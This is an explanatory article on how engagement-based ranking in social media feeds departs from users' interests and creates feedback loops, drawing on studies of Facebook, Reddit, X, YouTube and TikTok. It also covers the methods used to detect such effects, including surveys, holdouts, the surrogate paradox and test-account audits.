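- A 2019 analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scoring system.
- In a 2020 analysis of survey answers, posts with very high reach, above all the top 1% to 2%, were "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often.
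- Also in 2019, Facebook found that people outside the US, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mostly reposted copied content that had already done well.
- Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

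The finding about reach looks like extremal Goodhart, and the copied posts are a clear case of the adversarial form.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that the correlation between engagement and quality is easy to get wrong. If posts came in four equally common kinds, combining high or low engagement with high or low quality, the two would be unrelated. A feed that ranks on both would drop the posts that are low on both. Among the posts people actually see, every low-engagement post would then be of high quality, but only half of the high-engagement ones would be. An analyst with data only on those posts would find a negative correlation that the ranking had created. The participants knew about this problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship. Outsiders mostly cannot check that judgement, because the public summaries of the leaked analyses seldom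 specify whether the data covered all the posts available or only those shown.

Content that a platform scores as low quality may still be valuable to the viewer, such as a crude joke that delights them. The internal findings are therefore strong evidence that engagement departs from what platforms want to show, but weaker evidence that it departs from what users want to see.

### The case for ranking by engagement

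Engagement has a good record as a proxy for retention. At the workshop, several platforms reported long-running experiments in which users given a chronological feed spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it. These effects lasted for months or years. The published figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collected, cover time spent and impressions rather than retention. Some also cover how the content people saw changed.

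| Experiment | Activity with a chronological feed | Content with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent 3% lower after 10 days, and still falling | Not given |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent 20% lower over three months | Share of "untrustworthy" impressions 70% higher |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent 10% lower over three months | Share of "untrustworthy" impressions 20% higher |
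| Twitter, group started in 2016 | About 38% fewer impressions a day | Rate of "marginally abusive" impressions about 8% higher |

In Kleinberg's model, a drop in time spent could mean that people had stopped impulsively consuming content they didn't really want. Lower retention is less likely to have this explanation, because returning the next day is a more considered choice than scrolling to the next post. If people with chronological feeds are more likely to give up on a service, they probably got some value from the ranked feed. Participants in Milli's study also slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall.

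The last column suggests that turning off the algorithm may not clean up a feed. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, and spammers post a lot. But the column doesn't show that ranking by engagement improves content, because it compares two whole systems. The ranked feeds at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter also included terms meant to reduce low-quality material, and people with chronological feeds may have lost much of that protection. To find out what engagement contributes, a platform would have to rank some people's feeds by predicted engagement alone.

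The experiments also changed the feed only for their participants. Publishers kept writing for the ranked feed that nearly everyone else used, so participants with chronological feeds still read posts that engagement ranking had encouraged.

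## How ranking systems learn from their own output

Each ranking helps produce the data used to train later ones. It affects what viewers see and therefore what they do. Their actions are logged, and engineers use the log to train the next model, which produces a new ranking. Publishers also write posts to suit the feed, which changes the posts available to rank.

Click logs can be misleading because an item's position affects whether people click on it. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, by Chan, Choi and colleagues, cites an experiment in which people trusted Google's ranking enough to click highly placed links regardless of their quality or relevance. A model that ignores position would treat those clicks as evidence that the links deserved their high rank.

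The cycle becomes self-reinforcing when an item's exposure produces signals that earn it, or similar items, more exposure. This can happen because the system gathers signals only on items that people see. If it shows one of two equally good videos 10,000 times and the other ten times, it will have plenty of evidence about the first and almost none about the second, and it may keep choosing the first for that reason alone.

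The loop can also run through users, whose tastes and follow lists shift towards what they see, and through creators, if they notice which posts did well and make more of the same. Wiping the model and starting again would break the loop through data. It wouldn't immediately undo the other two, because users would keep their new tastes and follow lists, and creators would still be making the same sort of posts.

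### When exposure grows

A loop makes exposure grow when each impression leads, on average, to more than one further impression. In a hypothetical example, suppose 3% of viewers reply to a post, and each reply earns the post 40 further impressions. Every 1,000 impressions then produce 30 replies, which bring 1,200 impressions in the next round. Exposure grows by 20% each round and reaches about 2,490 impressions per round after five rounds.

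Now suppose some viewers also report the post, and each report removes 100 impressions from the next round.

| Share of viewers who report | Growth factor | Impressions in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 2,490 |
| 0.03% | 1.17 | 2,190 |
| 0.2% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.9 | 590 |

In general, the growth factor is a sum over all the actions people can take:

growth factor = Σ (actions per impression × further impressions each action brings)

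Actions that reduce exposure count as negative in the sum. Exposure grows from round to round if the sum is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In this example, a report removes two and a half times as many impressions as a reply adds, but replies are ten times as common as reports even in the last row. At a report rate of 0.03%, reports barely change the sum.

A feedback loop can add a lot of exposure without making it grow indefinitely. If a post starts with 1,000 impressions and each round brings 0.9 times as many as the last, the total approaches 10,000. This total is the starting number divided by 1 minus the factor, so at a factor of 0.5 it would be 2,000.

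A real post's exposure can't grow at a constant rate for long. The people most likely to reply may see the post first, so the reply rate may drop as it reaches others. If the reply rate falls by a tenth each round and nobody reports the post, exposure goes from 1,000 impressions to 1,200, 1,296, 1,260, 1,102 and 868. It peaks in the second round, whereas in the first example it reached 2,490. Limits on the age of posts and filters that remove posts viewers have already seen slow growth further.

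X's published weights aren't enough to calculate any post's growth factor, because the number of impressions an extra reply brings also depends on what the post competes with in thousands of other feeds.

### Rank and comments on Reddit

Chan and colleagues measured both halves of such a feedback loop from outside Reddit. They studied r/popular, a feed that shows everyone the same posts in the same order. Reddit probably bases the order on how recent a post is and how quickly it collects comments and votes. They captured the top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts.

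To get closer to cause and effect, they compared posts that had been similar in age, title, rank and earlier comments, but of which only some then received many comments or climbed the feed. Chan and colleagues found effects in both directions:

| Change to a post | Estimated effect over the next two minutes |
|---|---|
| More than 11 comments in ten minutes, instead of 11 or fewer | Odds of climbing up 10.6%; odds of falling down 11.6% |
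| More than 11 comments in ten minutes, instead of 11 or fewer | Odds of being in the top ten up 17.6% |
| Climbs at least one place | 8.0% more comments |
| Climbs at least five places | 10.2% more comments |

Comments raise a post's rank, and a higher rank brings more comments. But the loop looks weak, because climbing one place seems to do little to make a post climb again. In a separate regression, a post with twice as many recent comments had 7.3% higher odds of climbing. An 8% rise in comments is about a ninth of a doubling, so it would raise those odds by only about 0.8%. Votes may rise too, and an 8% rise in both would raise the odds by about 2.3%, using the regression's estimate for votes.

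That calculation is rough because it mixes the matched comparison with plain correlations and extends only minutes ahead. But it fits the posts' average stay of about six hours in the top 100. Older posts were much less likely to keep their place.

In the same audit, Chan and colleagues also tested whether hostile comments help a post more than other comments do. They counted a comment as undesired if software classed it as toxic or if it had been removed, presumably by a moderator or a bot. When a post climbed the feed, it received more undesired comments, but other comments increased in about the same proportion. A high share of undesired comments had no significant effect on whether a post moved up or down, except that when at least 31% of recent comments were undesired, a post had about 13% higher odds of being in the top ten two minutes later. Reddit seems mostly to have treated hostile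 comments like any others, so an argument could help a post as other discussion would, but this doesn't mean that the feed favours arguments.

Matching can't rule out every other explanation. For example, breaking news about a post's subject could bring it comments and votes at the same time. An older randomised experiment with music provides evidence that popularity leads to more popularity. When Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ranked songs by total downloads, success became more unequal and harder to predict than when they ordered the songs at random.

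### Retraining on data the system shaped

A fixed formula that counts recent comments would produce the Reddit result without any learning. Retraining adds another problem when a platform infers people's preferences from their behaviour without accounting for how its own recommendations affected that behaviour. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

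Researchers simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. In every round, ten new items appeared and each user picked one, based partly on their own taste and partly on its rank. The researchers compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on each user's true preferences. In one version they trained the system once, after 50 rounds, and in the other they retrained it every round after the first ten.

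Chaney and colleagues measured how similar users' behaviour became by dividing the number of items two users had both chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two users each pick ten items and have five in common, the result is 5 ÷ 15, or a third. People with similar tastes should often pick the same things, so some overlap is desirable, and the relevant comparison is with the overlap that ideal recommendations would produce.

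With a single round of training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated training, all four methods pushed it above the ideal, and it kept rising without a corresponding gain in users' benefit from their choices. The users who benefited least generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Because nobody's preferences changed, the feedback loop is enough to explain these results, since the system learned from choices it had influenced and then steered people towards similar ones.

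The methods also differed in how unevenly they spread attention across items. Matrix factorisation, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from who chose what, concentrated consumption on fewer items than matching items by their tags did, although both methods made users about equally similar to each other. A platform that measured only how similar its users had become would miss that difference.

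An ordinary accuracy test may not catch the problem either. Engineers often test a model by hiding part of the log and checking whether the model can predict it. If an earlier recommender influenced the hidden part too, models that resemble that recommender will tend to score better. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose public data many researchers use. The site recommends films based on the tastes of similar users, so methods that work the same way will probably do well on its data.

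The simulation shows that a recommender can narrow people's behaviour without changing what they like. Because the simulated people choose only one item per round, it can't show how large the effect is on a real platform.

### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of feedback loops in prediction. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. The paper's example is a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A watch-time prediction is performative if it leads a platform to show a video more prominently and people watch the video longer as a result.

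A prediction can change its own outcome even if that outcome is exactly what the platform wants, so performative prediction is distinct from Goodhart's law. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses this distinction.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses watch time to show how retraining behaves. In a simple version of his model, a video's average watch time has two parts. One is its own appeal, which doesn't depend on the ranking. The other is the current prediction multiplied by a number, *b*, for how strongly predictions influence viewing. Engineers observe the result and make it the next prediction:

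next prediction = appeal + *b* × current prediction

If the appeal is worth 10 seconds and the first prediction is also 10, the predictions develop like this:

| Influence *b* | First four predictions (seconds) | Where they end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | They grow without limit |

The threshold is 1, as in the model of exposure above. Below it, the predictions settle at the appeal divided by 1 − *b*. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. They proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) is suitably well behaved and small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms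 in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that there may be no single stable model when predictions strongly influence the data.

Hardt shows that strong influence need not cause runaway growth in predictions. Engineers routinely penalise large predictions during training, a technique called regularisation. In his model, a penalty of size *d* divides each new prediction by 1 + *d*. With *b* at 1.2 and *d* at 2.4, the predictions settle at about 4.5 seconds instead of growing for ever. This is far too low, since people would watch for about 15.5 seconds. But ranking depends only on the order of the predictions, and if *b* is the same for every video, that order follows the videos' own appeal.

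If *b* differs between videos, a loop can settle on the wrong order. Suppose a careful documentary has an appeal of 10 seconds and a *b* of 0.5, while a provocative clip has an appeal of 8 and a *b* of 0.7, because prominence helps it more. Without a penalty, the documentary settles at 20 seconds and the clip at 26.7, so the clip ranks first. Both predictions are accurate, so engineers who checked only for prediction errors would find nothing to fix. With a penalty of 2, the documentary would return to first place, settling at 4.0 while the clip settles at 3.5.

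Hardt suggests the stable part might represent a video's quality. It could equally represent how provocative the video is, since anything that holds attention regardless of rank would count. His result therefore weakens the case that retraining must run out of control, but it doesn't show that retraining finds what people value.

### Tastes that shift

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when recommendations change people's preferences, which Chaney and colleagues held fixed. It represents a person's interest in an item as a number, positive if the person likes the item and negative if not. In the paper's simulations, an interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 5 means a 99.3% chance.

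Interest is *degenerate* if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. In the weak form, it eventually passes every limit but may come back. In the strong form, it moves away in one direction and does not return.

Weak degeneracy roughly requires only that interest above some level always has some chance of rising, and interest below it some chance of falling. An interest that rose or fell on a coin toss would qualify, so weak degeneracy isn't a sign that exposure reinforces taste. The strong form also requires that each change has a maximum size and that extreme interests become more extreme by at least a fixed amount on average each time.

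In the simplest case, each time a person sees an item, their interest is multiplied by (1 + *k*) and then increased by a constant *c*. If *k* is 0.1 and *c* is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. If *k* is −0.1 and *c* is 0.05, interest settles at 0.5 whatever its starting value. Interest settles whenever *k* is between −2 and 0, and diverges when *k* is positive, unless it starts at exactly the value that a showing leaves unchanged.

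Jiang and colleagues then simulated five recommenders that chose five items at a time from a fixed pool of 100. All of them made the user's interests degenerate, though the one that chose at random did so most slowly. The fastest had exact information about how much each showing would change the user's interest in each item. All but the random one soon narrowed their selections to about five items. Adding some noise to a recommender that had perfect information about the user's current interests made the degeneration worse, because the noise led it to items for which interest could grow faster.

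Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that depends on the user's own dynamics. This follows from their model, where a person's interest in an item changes without limit if they keep seeing it. Whether real people behave like this has to be tested, and the answer probably varies. Someone who tires of a kind of video would have a negative *k*, and their interest would settle. The researchers acknowledge that interests can't be observed directly, so platforms would have to infer *k* from clicks, which also depend on what the system recommends.

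Shifting tastes can also defeat an attempt to reduce harm. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, consider a platform that never recommends harmful items. People can still find such items elsewhere if they ignore its recommendations. Let *a* be the chance that someone accepts a recommendation, and *h* the chance that someone choosing for themselves picks something harmful. If the platform gives harm a penalty of size *m*, its objective is:

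*a* − *m*(1 − *a*)*h* = (1 + *mh*)*a* − *mh*

If tastes are fixed, *h* is fixed too, and the objective always rises with *a*. The best ranking is then the one that gets the most clicks, however large the penalty for harm, so adding a harm term to the objective would not change the feed.

Recommendations can change *h* if they change people's tastes. Suppose a more sensational feed raises acceptance from 50% to 60%, but also raises *h* from 4% to 8%. The chance of a harmful choice rises from 2% to 3.2%, even though fewer people reject the recommendations. Chee and colleagues designed a ranking method that accounts for such shifts. In tests that combined real film ratings with simulated changes in taste, it did up to 77% better than the alternatives at balancing clicks against harm. The tests assumed that people's tastes move towards whatever they choose, so they don't show how often this shift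 happens in practice.

### Follow lists on X

Follow lists are easier to observe than tastes. In the randomised trial on X described earlier, Gauthier and colleagues examined whether people exposed to the algorithmic feed started following different accounts.

Of the 4,965 people who completed the trial, 1,206 were using the chronological feed when it began. The shift towards conservative opinions appeared when the researchers randomly moved some of this group to the algorithmic feed. For example, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those assigned to stay on the chronological feed. The other 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, and moving some of them to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on their political views.

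Gauthier and colleagues suggest that follow lists help explain this asymmetry. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithm followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

To see how these follow lists affected people's feeds, the researchers used a browser extension that recorded the posts each person would see under both settings. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. There had been no such difference at the start of the trial. Anyone who turned the algorithm off after the seven weeks would still have seen posts from the accounts it had led them to follow. The 60% estimate is less certain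 than the main results because only 599 people, across all the groups, ran the extension at the end.

Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the algorithm's effects persist by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the trial, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Adjusting for differences such as age and education didn't change the result, but the researchers say they can't rule out that people who pick a chronological feed have other traits, such as a stronger desire for control, that affect how they respond.

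The trial supports two links in the loop through people. The algorithm changed whom they followed, and those follows changed what they would see later. The trial doesn't show that the loop strengthened over time, because the researchers measured political views only once, after about seven weeks. The effect might still have been rising by then, or it might have levelled off in the first few days. The algorithm also had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on their hostility towards the other side, though one might expect both to change if it were driving people steadily to extremes.

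Other research gives even less support to that idea. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, meaning feeds that increasingly confine people to one kind of content. They also cite a large experiment during the 2020 US election, in which switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This could be because users still followed accounts they had found through the algorithm, and so kept seeing their posts. But the result would be the same if the algorithm had never affected their attitudes.

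### Creators who copy success

The feedback loop through producers has the least direct evidence. Chan and colleagues cite Gurjar and colleagues (2022), who found that after users went viral, they posted more often and made their posts more like the one that had succeeded. Chan and colleagues also cite research on YouTube creators who change their work to try to rank higher without knowing how the algorithm works. The Polish party that told Facebook it had switched to mostly negative posts described the same behaviour.

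In these accounts, creators respond to reward, or at least say they do. A full feedback loop would also require the new posts to change what the ranking model learns, and the retrained model to reward such posts more. Creators might instead post so many imitations that viewers get bored and the reward disappears. Ordinary feed experiments can't easily distinguish these outcomes, because the treatment and control groups see posts by the same creators.

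## Detecting misread signals and self-reinforcing loops

A log of clicks and replies looks much the same whether or not the ranking system correctly infers what people want. To find a misread signal, engineers have to compare the log with other evidence, such as human ratings, survey answers or the behaviour of people who got a different feed. Charting harmful posts is the easiest check but gives the weakest evidence, while experiments lasting months or years give the strongest. Outsiders usually have to rely on test accounts and volunteers.

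### Charting harm against predicted engagement

To chart how the share of harmful posts varies with predicted engagement, a platform asks people to rate each post in a random sample as harmful or not. It then sorts the posts into bands by predicted engagement and calculates the share of harmful posts in each band. If the share rises with predicted engagement, the scoring formula favours harmful posts unless something else in the ranking corrects for it.

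Massachi (2022), in *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*, argues that every platform could publish a chart of engagement against the share of posts that are harmful. Massachi worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team and co-founded the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety. The chart adapts Mark Zuckerberg's claim that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of what Facebook allows. Massachi uses the share of harmful posts instead because nobody can measure how close a post is to breaking a rule. The curve in the slides is an illustration and is not based on measured data.

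Outsiders have examined the posts that get the most engagement or views on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2016 BuzzFeed count in which half of the most-engaged-with posts about the US election were misinformation. They also cite the Integrity Institute's checks of the 20 most-viewed posts and links that Facebook listed in 2021 and 2022, which found that 60% to 80% failed basic tests of quality, such as having an identifiable author or original content. These lists leave out ordinary posts, which might fail the same tests nearly as often.

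Harmful posts are rare, so the full chart requires many rated posts. If 0.5% of posts in one band are harmful and 1% in another, reliably detecting the difference takes about 4,700 rated posts in each band.

The sample should come from all the candidates, including those the system ranked too low to show, because a feed that ranks on both engagement and quality can create a negative correlation between the two among the posts people see. The ratings can also mislead. If software does the rating and treats angry comments as a sign of harm, posts with many comments will look worse whatever they contain.

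Even a sound chart doesn't show which signal is responsible. Engineers can narrow it down by drawing a separate chart for each predicted action, which might show harm rising with predicted replies but not with predicted likes.

### Asking people what an action meant

An *item-level survey* asks a random sample of people about one item they have just seen, such as whether it was worth their time. The platform matches each answer with what that person did, then compares, for example, the answers of people who replied to a post with those of people who saw it and didn't reply.

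The comparison has to separate kinds of content. The table uses invented figures for the share of people who said a post was worth their time:

| Posts | People who replied | People who didn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 70% of 800 | 50% of 5,000 |
| Politics | 30% of 200 | 45% of 5,000 |
| Both together | 62% of 1,000 | 47.5% of 10,000 |

Replies to political posts are a sign of disapproval, even though replies look like a sign of approval when all posts are analysed together. A formula that gives every reply the same positive weight would therefore count disapproval of political posts as approval. The same method can show whether people watched a video for a long time because they liked it or because they were waiting for it to get to the point.

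Replies are also rare in a random sample. If one impression in 200 leads to a reply, 10,000 survey answers will include about 50 from people who replied, and a percentage estimated from those 50 will have a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. A platform can get enough answers by surveying people who replied at a higher rate than others, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates averages.

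Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Participants in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues often got different answers when they asked people whether a post made them angry than when they asked whether it might anger others. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

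A platform may also try several wordings of a survey question and keep the one whose answers best match its existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can use an innocuous question found this way to justify a more controversial demotion. The answers are poor evidence that the existing measures were right, because the platform chose the question for agreeing with them. Surveys also can't detect harm that people don't notice. For example, someone who believes a false story may sincerely say it was worth their time.

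### The surrogate paradox

Charts and surveys can show whether a proxy metric correlates with the goal, but even when the correlation is strong, a change that raises the proxy can lower the goal. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The name comes from medical trials, which often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, because the outcome of interest, such as survival, takes longer to observe. A drug can improve the surrogate and still shorten patients' lives.

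The same thing can happen in a feed. Suppose there are three kinds of post:

- Conversation starters get replies from 4% of viewers, and 60% of viewers find them worth their time.
- Plain updates get replies from 1%, and 30% find them worth their time.
- Provocations get replies from 6%, and 20% find them worth their time.

Engineers test two changes to a feed of 100 posts. Each replaces 15 plain updates with something that gets more replies.

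| Feed | Conversation starters | Plain updates | Provocations | Replies per 100 impressions | Worth the viewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 45 | 5 | 2.75 | 44.5% |
| More conversation | 65 | 30 | 5 | 3.20 | 49% |
| More provocation | 50 | 30 | 20 | 3.50 | 43% |

In the original feed, the reply rate and the share of satisfied viewers correlate at 0.67 across the 100 posts, so replies look like a good proxy. Engineers who judged the changes by replies would launch the feed with more provocation, which is the only changed feed that satisfies people less than the original. In that feed, the correlation drops to 0.08.

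A survey of the original feed could have warned the engineers if they had looked at provocations separately, but they might not have thought to, since only five in 100 posts were provocations. Trying the change on some people and measuring the goal directly is more reliable.

### Ignoring one signal at random

An experiment can show whether the way a system treats a signal causes people to see more of something. The platform ignores one signal for a randomly chosen group. For example, it might leave their replies to political posts out of their viewing history and drop predicted replies from the scores of those posts. It could also reverse the signal, so that replies to political posts lower the score instead of raising it. Over the following weeks, engineers count how many similar posts this group and a control group see, and survey both groups about what they saw.

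Suppose posts that provoke arguments make up 12% of the feed for a group whose ranking counts replies, and 9% for a group whose ranking ignores them. Counting replies then caused the extra three percentage points. People may want more of what they argue about, so the increase alone doesn't show that the system misread the replies. If the first group also found its feed less worthwhile, the system probably did misread them.

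To measure that, the platform needs a lot of survey answers. Suppose the share of "worth my time" answers rises from 40% to 41%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of answers needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.41 × 0.59) ÷ (0.41 − 0.40)² ≈ 38,000

Detecting a rise of five points would take about 1,500 answers per group, and detecting a rise of half a point would take about 151,000. If the platform shows the question after one impression in 1,000 and 5% of people answer, 38,000 answers require 760 million impressions. At 200 impressions per person per day, each group would need about 270,000 people for two weeks.

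An experiment that ignores replies for one group of users can also miss a misreading. Someone who writes an angry reply has usually spent time on the post, so a system that ignores the reply may still infer from dwell time that they want more posts like it. Engineers might then conclude that using replies as a signal does little harm, even though a system that relied on them would misread them. The groups need separate models, because a shared model trained on everyone's replies will still affect the feeds of people whose own replies it ignores.

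Testing every signal this way isn't practical. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the full ranking formula often has hundreds of terms and adjustments, and platforms can try only a small subset of the possible weights because each test must be large and run for a long time. No platform seems to have published such an experiment on a single signal.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

In 2022, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested how YouTube responds to user feedback without YouTube's help. *Does This Button Work?* reports on data from 22,722 volunteers who installed Mozilla's browser extension, and Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains the experiment. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. For each person, Mozilla randomly chose whether the button sent YouTube one of four existing signals or, in the control group, nothing. People in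 every group pressed the same button, so the groups should have differed only in what YouTube received.

Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a video that someone had rejected and one that YouTube recommended to them later. If the two were too similar, the second counted as a bad recommendation. Engadget gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented:

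| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

All four signals reduced similar recommendations, which contradicts the belief that disliking a YouTube video leads to more recommendations like it. The experiment doesn't show how a dislike affects other people's recommendations.

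Bad recommendations were uncommon even in the control group, where about 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations were too similar to a rejected video. If the percentages in the table applied to that rate, "not interested" would leave about 20 and "don't recommend channel" about 13. Mozilla calls the controls inadequate, and someone trying to avoid war footage could reasonably find 13 too many. Mozilla also claims that YouTube isn't really interested in what its users want, which the experiment didn't measure.

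"Don't recommend channel" is the option with the most specific stated effect. Recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of the total to 0.1%. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because people went back to the channel themselves, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

Mozilla also tested whether people use a feedback button more when it is more visible. People who saw the more visible button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people who had only YouTube's own controls. That difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people gave feedback very often. Among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times in total, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was significant. However, the button could have pushed some people over the 50-time limit and out of the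 analysis, which weakens this second comparison.

### Long holdouts

A platform usually tests a change for one or two weeks before launching it. To measure slower effects, it can keep a *holdout*, a random group that doesn't get the change, often for six months or more. Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments in which the later result reversed the early one:

| Experiment | Early result | Later result |
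|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from a group's ranking | Impressions up by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered within three months and rose above the holdout's |

At Facebook, the terms against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show adverts made the most difference. A short test would have favoured removing them, and a short test at YouTube would have favoured keeping the tabloid videos. Both are real cases of the surrogate paradox, with activity in the first weeks as the proxy and long-run activity as the goal. People may use a feed less only after they have had time to learn that it keeps disappointing them.

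These reports are second-hand. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's early result from a leaked document and its later one from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. YouTube's figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, quoted in a book by John Doerr. The reports don't give the size of either company's later result. Companies also have more reason to talk about cases where quality helped them, so two examples don't show that it usually does.

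A holdout can mislead if the analysis includes only people who are still active. Suppose 900 people use an app for ten minutes a day and 100 use it for one minute, an average of 9.1 minutes. If a change drives away the 100 light users, the average among those left rises to ten minutes, although total use has fallen. Counting zero minutes for each person who left gives the correct average of nine.

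Engineers can detect a self-reinforcing loop by tracking how the gap between the groups changes over time. An ordinary effect appears early and then levels off, whereas a loop should keep widening the gap as long as the loop keeps growing. Slow changes in people's habits could also widen the gap, so engineers also need to check whether the models' predictions are becoming more different. As with the shorter experiments, this requires a separate model for each group.

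A holdout doesn't measure how a ranking changes what creators post, because users in the holdout and users on the new ranking see posts by the same creators. When Facebook compared its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a holdout in 2018, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, but many users surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse. Both findings could be true if publishers responded to the ranking with posts that made everyone's feed worse, including the holdout's. A platform could instead change the ranking for whole countries, but there are few countries to compare and they differ in many other ways.

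Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation are even harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 157,000. A change concentrated in a small group can also be hard to detect in the average, since a 10% effect on a tenth of users averages to 1% across all users. A null result for all users therefore doesn't rule out harm to some of them, such as people with eating disorders who see many diet videos.

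### Test accounts and donated feeds

Outsiders, who can't change a platform's ranking, can study it by creating test accounts that behave in a fixed way and recording what the platform shows them. They can also ask real users to share their feeds, as in the audits of Twitter and X by Milli, Epstein and their colleagues. Donated feeds show what real people see, but volunteers may not be typical, and their other behaviour affects the results. Test accounts remove that variation, but they don't behave like any particular real person.

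Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 140 test accounts to study the same buttons that Mozilla studied. In August 2022, they had each account watch 40 videos on one of four topics (the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right), then used one method 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. The table shows the average change in the topic's share of homepage recommendations.

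| Repeated action | Change |
|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete from watch history | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch politically neutral news instead | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

"Not interested" had the smallest effect in Mozilla's experiment and the largest in Liu and colleagues' study, probably because the two measured different things. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as they liked after rejecting a video, and may have watched similar ones. Liu and colleagues' test accounts repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else. Mozilla's result is probably closer to the effect of occasional use, while Liu and colleagues show what persistent use can achieve. Few people are likely to be that persistent, and in Liu and colleagues' survey about 44% of adult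 YouTube users in the US didn't know the button existed.

In both studies, the actions had weaker effects on recommendations next to a playing video than on homepage recommendations. For the test accounts, none of the actions significantly changed the recommendations next to a video. The video being played may give YouTube more information about what to suggest than the viewer's past objections do.

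The percentages for test accounts are based on small samples. Liu and colleagues ran five accounts for each combination of topic and action, and recorded ten homepage recommendations per account at each stage. The drop from 26% to 2% after pressing "not interested" on right-wing videos is therefore a change from 13 recommendations to one, out of 50.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) improved on this method in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* by cloning TikTok accounts. They recorded the data an account sent to TikTok about the videos it had watched, then sent the same data from new accounts. They could then treat several accounts with the same history differently.

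In one test, all the accounts had a history of watching cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it and 16% for accounts that skipped it. It made up 4.75% for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested", which was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history.

The accounts that pressed "Not Interested" watched each cooking video first. If watch time had outweighed the button press, they would have seen more cooking videos than the accounts that skipped them. They saw far fewer, so in this test at least, TikTok did not count watching a video and then pressing "Not Interested" as approval.

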